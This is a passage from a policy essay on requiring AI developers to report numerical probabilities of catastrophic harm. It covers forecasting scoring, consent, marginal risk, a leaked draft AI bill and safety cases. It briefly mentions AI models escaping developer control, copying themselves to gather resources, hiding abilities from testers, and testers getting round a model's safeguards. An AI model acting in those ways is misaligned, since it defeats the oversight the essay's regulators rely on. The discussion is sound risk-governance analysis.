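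Newer critics have tried to explain why more evidence may not help. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* borrows a point from the philosopher Alan Hájek: calling a probability a personal belief doesn't remove the need for a reference class, because the believer still has to decide what kind of event is in question. AI extinction could be a case of new technology going wrong or of a species-level catastrophe, and each description suggests a different number. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case from inside Bayesian statistics, where

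odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly one theory predicted the evidence compared with its rival. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety both predict everything seen so far equally well, the ratio is 1. Someone who started with a probability of doom of 90 percent, or of 1 percent, then keeps that estimate however many uneventful years go by.

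A commenter objected that astronomers on a planet that had never suffered an impact could still work out what an approaching moon-sized rock would do. Arguments about AI also draw on economics, algorithms and politics, all of which can be checked. The reply was that the astronomers agree on the mechanism, whereas the AI debate is about the mechanism. That difference is real, but a ratio of exactly 1 seems too strong, because theories of AI do make different predictions about the next few years, and some of those predictions fail. The essay's own remedy depends on such differences. Rival camps would agree in advance on a precursor, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on how each camp would revise its estimate if that happened. A regulator could ask developers for the probabilities of precursors like this one.

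### One model and one bounded harm

The outcome "more than $1 billion of cyber damage within a year, with this model's help" has a stated severity and deadline, and it is closer to past events. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) thinks the uncertainty in most questions about AI catastrophe comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. He makes an exception for cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics and have causes analysts can trace step by step. Murray and colleagues gave SaferAI's experts material of this kind, so a reference class exists for ransomware attacks on small companies.

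It doesn't show how much a new model adds, so the experts had to judge that themselves. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which describes SaferAI's cyber models, says that controlled studies of attackers working with and without AI would ideally replace that judgement.

The other gap is between common attacks and catastrophic ones. An analyst could try the asteroid method and extrapolate from many small losses to a few huge ones, but the answer depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as losses grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attack in 100 costs more than $1 million. If the share of attacks above a given loss is inversely proportional to that loss, one in 100,000 will cost more than $1 billion. If the share is inversely proportional to the loss to the power of 1.5, about one in three million will. A sample of ordinary attacks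 might fit both curves tolerably well, even though their estimates for billion-dollar attacks differ about thirtyfold. The physics of asteroids is well understood, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what limits the damage from a cyberattack.

There is much less data on biological attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies almost unchanged to loss of control, even for a single model over a single year, because there are neither past cases nor a theory. The total that Collman and colleagues want is harder still to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes the economist Frank Knight's kind of uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them, from "radical uncertainty", where they can't even complete the list. A percentage for causes that a company hasn't foreseen is by definition an estimate for events missing from the list.

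Defining the harm precisely also doesn't create evidence about it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of precisely defined harms, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, over five years. They gave catastrophe at least a 10 percent probability in 18 of 24 risk areas under business as usual. If the 18 areas were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by the early 2030s would be at least 85 percent. The areas surely overlap, so the experts needn't have believed that, but it's hard to know what overall probability they did believe.

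Some evidence suggests that bounded questions are easier. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, wrote in a forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, that skilled forecasters and specialists have so far been relatively aligned on AI's biological and cyber risks. Both groups could still be wrong.

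### Can a track record show whom to trust?

A developer that can't fully explain its estimate might point to its past forecasts instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that past forecasts are weak evidence of how well someone predicts rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states an event's true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts from each it would take to have a 95 percent chance that F outscores G.

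The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a forecast of 1 percent earns −4.6 if the event happens and −0.01 if it doesn't. The Brier score uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. These rough figures leave out constant factors, which raise them to about two billion and two trillion.

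However, in the example, F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck in which events each drew. When both answer the same questions, that luck cancels, because they give identical answers to the 99 percent of questions whose true probability is above 1 percent.

Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and *p* for a true probability below it. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − *p* on G. If it does happen, which has probability *p*, F loses ln(ε/*p*). F's average lead per question, over all questions, is therefore approximately

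∫₀^ε [(ε − *p*) − *p* ln(ε/*p*)] d*p* = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4.

Nearly all of the variance comes from the few rare events that do happen:

∫₀^ε *p* [ln(ε/*p*)]² d*p* = ε²/4.

Both are 0.000025. After *N* questions F's expected lead is *N*ε²/4, with a standard deviation of √*N* × ε/2. If the lead follows a bell curve, F is ahead 95 percent of the time once the expected lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations, so

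*N* = (2 × 1.645/ε)² ≈ 108,000.

The bell curve slightly understates the sample size needed, since only about five of the rare events would happen in a sample of that size. Correcting for this raises the required sample to about 140,000. Under the Brier score, it is about 80,000. Either way, the task is very large, but at least roughly a thousand times smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

A regulator could further reduce the number of questions needed by dropping those on which the forecasters agree. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, so between 1,100 and 1,400 of those would be enough. Large errors are even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about someone who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million, and they call systematic overestimation of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable". But if that person gives 1 percent to each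 of 300 independent events and the forecasts are right, about three should happen, and there is only a 5 percent chance that none will. Lower forecasts are harder to test, and discrediting a forecast of one in 10,000 this way takes about 30,000 events.

So the claim of undetectability is wrong as a general statement, but a regulator would still struggle to use the correction. Two developers that each forecast the harm from their own model are forecasting different events, so the original assumption applies again, and with it the figure in the billions. MacKay (2025) concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?*, a short introduction to scoring, that there is no fair way to compare scores earned on different sets of events. The regulator would have to give every developer the same list of questions, with many rare events on it, and wait for the outcomes. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions,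 and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 have known outcomes so far.

A forecaster's average score also depends on the mix of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5 percent base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events and ordinary on the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but is somewhat better at the coin tosses gets about 0.1. A regulator who ranked companies by overall score would favor the second forecaster, even though the first is better at predicting rare events such as catastrophes.

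Short records also favour optimists. Suppose that 100 independent accidents each have a 1 percent chance of happening, and that one company estimates 1 percent for each while another estimates 0.01 percent. There is a 37 percent chance that no accident happens, in which case the second company gets the better score. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) found the same bias in a standard statistical test of financial forecasts, where the number of extreme outcomes matters rather than the number of days. In 250-day stretches of data from seven stock indices, 18.4 percent of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9 percent of those that favoured the more cautious one. Before looking at any observations, a regulator can at least check whether the expected amount of data would be enough to tell two forecasts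 apart, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends for earthquake forecasts.

Even a long record of accurate forecasts might not carry over to a new kind of event. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a brilliant election forecaster who predicted an alien landing shouldn't persuade anyone. The tournament's early results are consistent with this, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The same results are some evidence against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's views, that skilled forecasters deserve more trust on extinction than AI experts do, if anyone deserves it. The forecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall, but the forecasters did worse on AI. For example, the forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level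 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the specialists gave it 8.6 percent.

### Reasons the public could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor have a political argument as well as a statistical one. They hold that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, an official who stops companies from releasing open models owes people an explanation, and it has to come from whoever made the forecast. The need for an explanation is greater when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall on some people more than others. They don't object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

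Tokson replies that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge number of existing laws and prevent most new ones. He seems to be right about the literal wording, because reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many kinds of regulation. But his reply doesn't defeat a weaker version of the principle, that officials who restrict people should be able to give reasons others can examine. Experts' feeling that the probability is about 10 percent is a weak reason by that standard.

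This objection is fairly weak against a duty to report an estimate. The duty restricts a company only by making it do some work, and it is justified because the public lacks information, which is true whether the risk is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts to come with a clear account of the method and the evidence, so a law that required this account along with the number would meet one of their demands. They would have a much stronger complaint against a law that blocked a release whenever the estimate passed a fixed limit. The developer could hardly call its own figure unreasonable, but customers who lost access to the model could ask why the figure was 0.025 and not 0.015, and there might be no good answer.

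They also deliberately concentrate on reasons why forecasts might be too high, because the people who want restrictions cite high numbers and therefore carry the burden of proof. A developer, by contrast, would cite a low number to show that it should be allowed to proceed, so by the same reasoning it would have to answer the suspicion that its number is too low.

### Acting without a reliable number

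Tokson argues more broadly that governments have never waited for exact risk figures before regulating. They have regulated genetic modification, pandemics and climate change based on estimates and guesses, though he grants that the uncertainty about AI is greater. When a new technology brings a non-trivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. Under this strategy, a government should regulate if the worst case without regulation is extinction and the worst case with it is slower growth.

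Maximin needs hardly any probabilities, so Tokson's argument gives little support to people who want to require them. If a government can justify regulation without a reliable number, it has less reason to make companies produce one. Maximin does require an initial judgement that the risk is more than trivial. For that, Tokson relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should ignore figures of this kind.

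The strategy also doesn't help a government choose when both options could end in catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If they might be right, the worst case is equally bad either way, and the government has to judge which option makes it less likely. That is a question about probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor have already answered in words. Hickman asks by how much the risk would increase. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and she asks what range they mean.

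### An objection from someone who expects disaster

Some people who take the danger seriously also dislike the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is among the best-known predictors of extinction from AI. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky (2008) advised against making up probabilities without a decent basis. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. Calling a gut feeling "one in a thousand" doesn't mean that such events will happen one time in a thousand.

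His example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had published papers showing that it couldn't destroy the world. A conference speaker gave at least a one in 1,000 chance that the papers contained an error, and at least a one in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they did. Multiplied together, these give one in a million, apparently too much to risk. Yudkowsky had no objection to the worry itself. He objected to the numbers, for three reasons:

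- they gave shaky reasoning an undeserved air of authority;
- they drew attention away from the general rule, which would ban any experiment whose safety argument might contain a mistake;
- they suggested that another physics paper could lower the risk, when the same speaker could have said "but that paper might be wrong too" and produced the same figures again.

The last of these is a serious problem for estimates of total AI risk. If a company adds 5 percent for causes it hasn't foreseen, no safety test on any particular cause clearly reduces that 5 percent. The company could go on reporting the same number forever, even though it looks like a measurement that could improve. A legislator might do better to debate the underlying rule directly, by asking how much unexplained risk a company may take and who decides.

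The essay accepts some estimates. Yudkowsky thought that any numerical foundation was probably better than a vague feeling, and that putting feelings into numbers could reveal inconsistencies, as it did with Hickman's sceptic. An estimate based on counted ransomware attacks would largely meet his standard. An expert's guess about how much a future model will help attackers mostly wouldn't, however carefully it was elicited. He also admitted to being inconsistent himself. A lottery machine with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him more than the collider did, yet he doubted that he could make a million statements as certain as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He left the conflict unresolved because changing one number to fit the other wouldn't make either accurate.

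Lohn proposes a way to keep the numbers while showing how little evidence may support them. Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for a star covers one side in six, the evidence against covers two, and ignorance covers the remaining three. Asked for the probability of a star, the person would reasonably say one in three, based on the sides already seen, but that answer would not show the ignorance. Lohn would have experts on AI risk report all three shares. The probability is then the share for catastrophe divided by the sum of the shares for and against. An expert with 25 percent for, 75 percent against and no ignorance would get the same probability, 25 percent, as one with 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and 99.6 percent ignorance, though a regulator would want to treat the two very differently.

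Lohn admits that experts would be guessing at these shares too, and that the methods for combining several experts' answers sometimes give strange results. He recommends still asking for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. A legislator could easily add both questions to a reporting duty. A company that answered "1 percent, with almost no evidence either way" would at least have warned the regulator not to rely on the 1 percent.

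## The objection that a stated number makes catastrophic risk seem acceptable

A company that reported "1 percent, with almost no evidence either way" would be candid about its ignorance, but some critics would object to the 1 percent even if the evidence for it were perfect. They think no company should run a 1 percent risk of global catastrophe, and that reporting the risk on an official form makes it look like an ordinary business risk.

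This objection combines three claims: that nobody should discuss how much risk is tolerable, because none is; that a company may not impose the risk on people who haven't agreed to it; and that filing the number with a government turns a risk the company took privately into one the government has approved. These claims need separate answers, because someone can believe, for example, that companies need the public's consent without believing that the only tolerable risk is zero.

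### Is zero the right limit?

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but, by a passenger's estimate, has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has an even stronger duty not to release a model that might take control from humans, because far more people could die, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, and the company hasn't asked the people at risk.

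But he doesn't think the limit can be zero. He wouldn't object if the driver suggested a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. Crossing a street even has a tiny chance of leading to a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo did in 1914. A rule against every risk above zero would forbid everything. So the critics have to claim that the risk must be negligible, and someone then has to define negligible and show that the risk is below that level.

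One in a million might sound negligible. With eight billion people alive, however, a one in a million chance of killing everyone means

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths,

which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He gives this result serious weight but doesn't treat it as conclusive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses. If the calculation includes 10¹⁶ possible future people, the expected deaths rise from 8,000 to 10 billion. Some estimates of the future population are so large that even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives trillions of expected deaths, and anyone who took that literally could never cross a street.

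A probability doesn't determine what risk is tolerable, and the critics are right that people could treat it as if it did. But the taxi story hardly supports keeping the number secret, since the passenger refuses because she has worked out that the risk is 1 percent. If she had heard only "I've done this before, it's pretty safe", she might have agreed to the ride.

Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson's own is 2 percent, because AI might help to avert other dangers to humanity. Häggström won't give a figure for his own, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

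He warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next and for every rival's model. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.058 percent, or roughly one in 1,700.

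The releases may not be independent, though. The risk might depend entirely on whether a training method that all the companies share produces models with dangerous goals. In that case, 35 releases might together carry little more risk than one. A regulator who received 35 separate estimates of 2 percent couldn't tell whether the total risk was close to 2 percent or 51 percent. This is a good reason to require an estimate for a whole period, such as a year, alongside any estimate for a single model.

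### What consent would require

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient learns the risks of a treatment and can refuse it. Häggström doubts that the idea can extend to technologies that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, a single objector could stop any large project, and much of the technological progress that made societies rich would never have happened. Without a veto, individuals can't opt out, so the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considers it inappropriate to speak of informed consent.

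Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent through democratic politics. He thinks they would need it even if nothing catastrophic happened, because their success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Real consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He saw no such elections when he wrote in August 2025.

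A company that publishes an estimate of a 1 percent risk hasn't obtained this consent, just as a patient who has read about the dangers of an operation hasn't agreed to have it. The consent argument is therefore a strong objection to treating disclosure as sufficient, but a poor objection to disclosure itself, because voters can't be well informed if companies keep their estimates secret. The argument also counts against confidential filing, because an elected minister who read a secret estimate could claim to be acting for the public, but the public couldn't judge what risk the minister had accepted.

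Even a fully informed national vote would leave out most of the people exposed. If American voters approved of an American company risking human extinction, people in India and Brazil would still have had no say. No domestic reporting law can solve this problem, whether it requires developers to state the risk as a number or describe it in words.

### Judging each company by what it adds

A company might try to avoid the question of consent by reporting only its marginal risk, arguing that it didn't create the danger and that its own model hardly changes it. But people don't usually accept this excuse from someone who endangers others. Suppose a mine owner's dam has a 1 percent chance each year of bursting and flooding the village below. An equally dangerous dam at the mine next door wouldn't entitle the owner to leave it that way.

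The excuse may also be weaker than it sounds, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five of them contributed equally to a total risk of 10 percent, each would be responsible for about 2 percent. Almost everyone who found a 10 percent risk outrageous would also object to a 2 percent risk.

But in some situations, each company's marginal risk is much smaller than its share. Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies are each 60 percent likely to build superintelligent AI, that the first system built decides the outcome, and that the outcome is a catastrophe half the time. The chance that at least one company succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6 percent, so the total risk is 46.8 percent. If one company dropped out, the risk would be (1 − 0.4²) × 0.5, or 42 percent. Each company can therefore truthfully report that it adds only 4.8 percentage points. The three reports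 add up to 14.4 points, less than a third of the total risk, because each company assumes that the other two will continue.

Developers could also easily meet a limit on the risk added by each release by releasing models more often, in smaller steps. If ten companies each added 0.1 percentage points of risk a month, no single release would look alarming, but the total risk would rise by 12 percentage points in a year.

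Marginal risk is still the right measure for a company deciding whether to stop alone. A legislature can restrain every company in its jurisdiction at once, so it needs to know the total risk. If it asked only for marginal figures, it would accept each company's assumption that nobody can stop the others.

### Who decides how much is too much

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, is mainly about military uses of AI, but its central complaint applies more widely. No public body has decided how much risk from AI society will tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and organizations focused on AI safety have meanwhile taken over that decision, using a supposed arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks to justify their own standards. They would disagree with Häggström about how seriously to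 take the risk of extinction, but all three agree that the companies have no right to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West want AI in military and safety-critical systems to meet the kind of risk thresholds that grew out of nuclear engineering, so they don't object to numbers as such. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate the risk, and public institutions should decide what is acceptable, taking account of what people value and fear. He saw experts making that decision themselves as a sign of an autocratic society.

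For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life, and a design target of one in 100 million. An AI system with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would expose each person to Starr's upper limit. That averages out to 800,000 expected deaths a year, but the deaths would all come in a single disaster that left no survivors. The same number seems tolerable for a reactor and intolerable for AI because it measures only individual risk, the chance that a given person dies. Khlaaf and Myers West explain that Starr also considered societal risk, which concerns events that kill many people at once. A government can't apply a nuclear limit to AI without first deciding how much worse one disaster is than the same number of scattered deaths.

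Starr's division of work fits a reporting duty quite well, since the company would estimate the probability and a public body would decide whether it was too high. It fits less well with Collman and colleagues' request that each company also state how much residual risk it would accept. That answer could be useful evidence of how reckless a company is. But if a regulator adopted it as the standard, the company would be making the decision that Khlaaf and Myers West want to take away from it. The division also assumes that whoever estimates the risk has no stake in the result, which isn't true of a developer that wants to sell its model.

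### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

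Several outlets treated the limit as permission to kill 50 people. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". Truthdig titled its article *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026), and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) cited critics who thought the proposal let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts".

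The governance consultant Neely (2026) answered in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that a threshold for blocking a release doesn't imply that smaller harms are acceptable. This is logically correct. A law that lets police impound any car driven at twice the speed limit doesn't imply that driving at one and a half times the limit is acceptable.

Under this draft, however, if Commerce couldn't block a model, almost nobody could. No other federal agency could suspend it. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk. Tech Times UK cautioned that the government might still have had other legal options. The headlines exaggerated but had some basis, because the figure of 50 limited what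 officials could do as well as what companies had to worry about.

The draft set a limit on severity but gave no probability, so the dispute is imperfect evidence about risk estimates. It does show the effect of leaving a probability out. A model that is almost certain to help kill 40 people has an expected death toll of about 40, while one with a 1 percent chance of helping to kill a million has an expected toll of about 10,000. The first falls below the limit, however certain the deaths are. The second is far above it in severity, but a judge would have to decide whether a 1 percent risk counts as "imminent".

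According to Hashim, the judge would decide on a ban without deferring to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. The draft omitted a probability, but a judge would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate, under instructions that favoured release.

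AI safety advocates mostly worried about who would hold power. Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, partly because evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set a standard for a safe model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it.

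Neely thought that companies tend to set such limits where they can meet them, and complained that the numbers in the debate now come from the people who build the models. That isn't quite right about these numbers, which California had enacted a year earlier. Anthropic had taken a definition that the legislature wrote for reporting and used it to restrict when the government could intervene. That change of use seems more worrying than the numbers. A legislature that required probability estimates should expect companies to propose similar changes later.

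The reaction is also some evidence against the idea that numbers make people complacent, since journalists and campaigners were furious when they saw a figure for deaths. Supporters of risk estimates expect a high published probability to anger the public in the same way and lead them to refuse the risk. But 50 deaths are easier to picture than a probability of 0.1 percent, and people who already follow AI policy aren't typical readers. Experiments on how officials respond to numbers are better evidence about complacency.

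### When a filing looks like permission

Companies can take large risks without stating any number. Häggström recalls that OpenAI, in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 probably couldn't do so yet, added that "further research is needed", and released the model. He compares this with the first nuclear test, which went ahead even though the physicists who had studied whether it could ignite the atmosphere still thought further work "highly desirable".

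These cases support the usual reply to the critics, that a company releasing a model without an estimate takes the same risk, but nobody can see it. But they don't fully answer the worry about official approval. Suppose a company files an estimate of 1 percent, the regulator reads it and does nothing, and the catastrophe happens. The company can say that the government knew. Even if nothing goes wrong, other companies may conclude that regulators accept a 1 percent risk. A government that never received an estimate has at least not appeared to endorse one. This is probably the strongest part of the objection, and it applies specifically to a legal duty, since a figure that a company volunteers on its own website has no official standing.

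Legislators could reduce the problem by stating that a filing isn't an approval and gives the company no defence in court. American securities law similarly requires a share prospectus to state that the regulator has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. According to TechSpot, Anthropic warned investors in its preliminary prospectus that AI could end the human race, and presumably nobody thinks the regulator consented to that risk by receiving the document.

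Häggström would go further and require developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that they could do so today, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will face, and a capable model might hide its abilities from testers. Under this rule, a company could file any estimate, but it couldn't release the model until it had persuaded someone else that the estimate was right, and a regulator's failure to respond would block the release.

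A disclaimer does little good if the officials who receive the estimate have no power to act on it. They would know about a risk they couldn't reduce, while the public might assume that somebody was in charge. If the officials can halt a release, they have to defend a decision not to.

In November 2026, MPs from three parties on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a position close to Starr's division of work. They wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about the risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research. The first of the ten gaps they found in Britain's arrangements was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. They also noted that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, isn't a regulator. It depends on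 the companies' voluntary cooperation, and nothing guarantees action when its assessment of a model differs from the developer's. The other gaps included the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

A public limit doesn't satisfy someone who believes that no catastrophic risk is acceptable. The phrase "acceptable harms" could inspire the same headlines as Anthropic's figure of 50 deaths, and a parliament that set a limit of one in a million would be accepting that risk on everyone's behalf. The difference is that voters can remove the people who chose the limit. A parliament could also, in effect, refuse to accept the risk by choosing a limit so low that no developer could currently show that it had complied.

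If the limit includes a probability, somebody has to estimate the risk to find out whether a company has exceeded it, so this answer to the critics still tends to require numerical estimates. The public body could partly avoid this problem by following the advice of Koessler and colleagues and turning its risk limit into capability thresholds itself, rather than leaving that to the companies. The value judgement would be public, but the public body would have to make the difficult estimate, and critics could dispute that estimate.

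British MPs have limited power over most advanced AI models because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction develop them. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote on 30 November that the Prime Minister had taken up many of the report's principles that day.

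## The objection that numbers crowd out reasoned safety arguments

If a parliament set a limit and made developers file estimates, officials would have to check the filings. Suppose, with invented figures, that the legal limit is 0.02 catastrophic attacks a year and a company submits a 300-page safety case with an estimate of 0.01 on the first page. An official can compare the two figures in a minute. Reading the argument would take a week, and an official who rejected the filing over a weak step on page 180 would have to defend that judgement against the company's lawyers. Approving the filing because 0.01 is less than 0.02 would be much easier to defend.

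The company would soon learn that the page with the probability estimate matters most. It would put its best analysts on the estimate and neglect the other 299 pages. Someone who raises this objection can accept that the estimate is honest and fairly accurate. Their complaint is that producing it would take staff and attention away from the written argument for why the system is safe, which they consider more useful.

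Few people understand both AI and biological weapons. They are the natural choice to estimate the risk, write the safety case and review it for the government, but they can't do all three at once.

The effect should be strongest where a fixed limit decides the outcome, and weaker where the estimate is one document among several. Capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues prefer for now, could also crowd out reasoning, because a company that must pass a test of dangerous abilities has the same reason to concentrate on the test, and an official has the same reason to read only the result.

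### What the number leaves out

Suppose the company's top claim is that its new model is acceptably safe to release, as far as novices making a known pathogen are concerned. Three smaller claims support it, each with some evidence (all invented):

- The model refuses to help. Of 40 testers who tried to get round its safeguards, two succeeded.
- Novices who get round the safeguards still fail in the laboratory. In a large trial where the model gave them written advice, only one in 100 completed the procedure.
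- The company catches such users before they finish. Its staff spotted nine out of ten colleagues who posed as attackers.

The company also acknowledges that nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with live video, even though the new model can watch a user's work that way and correct mistakes.

If 200 people a year tried to misuse the model, these results would give

200 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 attacks a year,

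which is the estimate on the first page. Nobody could learn about the video from it. Yet the gap is probably the most important thing in the filing, because the trial tested something less helpful than the product the company wants to sell. An official who knew about it could let the company release the model with video switched off until someone had run the trial again.

Readers can also tell when a reasoned safety argument is out of date. If somebody publishes a reliable way around the safeguards, readers know which claim has failed and what the company can still rely on. By contrast, two companies might both report a probability of 0.01 even though one had run a trial and the other had guessed.

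Most of this loss occurs only if companies file the number alone, which hardly anyone proposes. Collman and colleagues want companies to explain how they arrived at each figure. The objection therefore depends on officials not reading the explanation, or on companies writing a worse one than they would if no number were required.

### What safety engineers expect

Engineers in older industries expect more from a written safety argument than AI developers have so far provided. Safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this tradition with the safety cases AI companies and researchers have sketched since 2024. It finds that the companies and researchers adopted the name and basic idea but left out much of the method.

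The main complaint is that an AI safety case usually starts when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing unacceptable and argues that it is safe to release. An aircraft maker instead points to engineering decisions over years of development, each of which removed or reduced a particular danger, and testing is only one step among many. For an AI model, a comparable record would cover whether the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, what it considered before adopting a design whose reasoning is hard to read, and how it monitors the model until retiring it.

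An estimate calculated only from tests of a finished model would have the same weakness. But the weakness arose in documents that rarely contain numbers, so numbers can't have caused it. Feakins and colleagues describe the vast majority of AI safety case analyses as qualitative. They found that one published template about cyberattacks attached evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument connecting the two.

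They favor neither qualitative nor quantitative arguments. They consider qualitative arguments an accepted method, and they expect many quantitative techniques to be hard to apply to AI. For example, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but people have long doubted how practical this is even for modest software, and a large neural network is far more complex.

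Feakins and colleagues see promise in safety integrity levels, which are grades of rigour that engineers assign to protective equipment. An engineer assesses the risk of a hazard, works out how much it must be reduced, and chooses a grade to match. If a dangerous event would happen once in ten years without protection, and the limit is once in 10,000 years, then the protection may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it has to act. They compare these grades with the security levels that AI companies tie to capabilities, though the companies define their own levels, whereas industry standards usually define safety integrity levels. The calculation also requires knowing how often the event would happen without protection, which is in dispute for most AI catastrophes.

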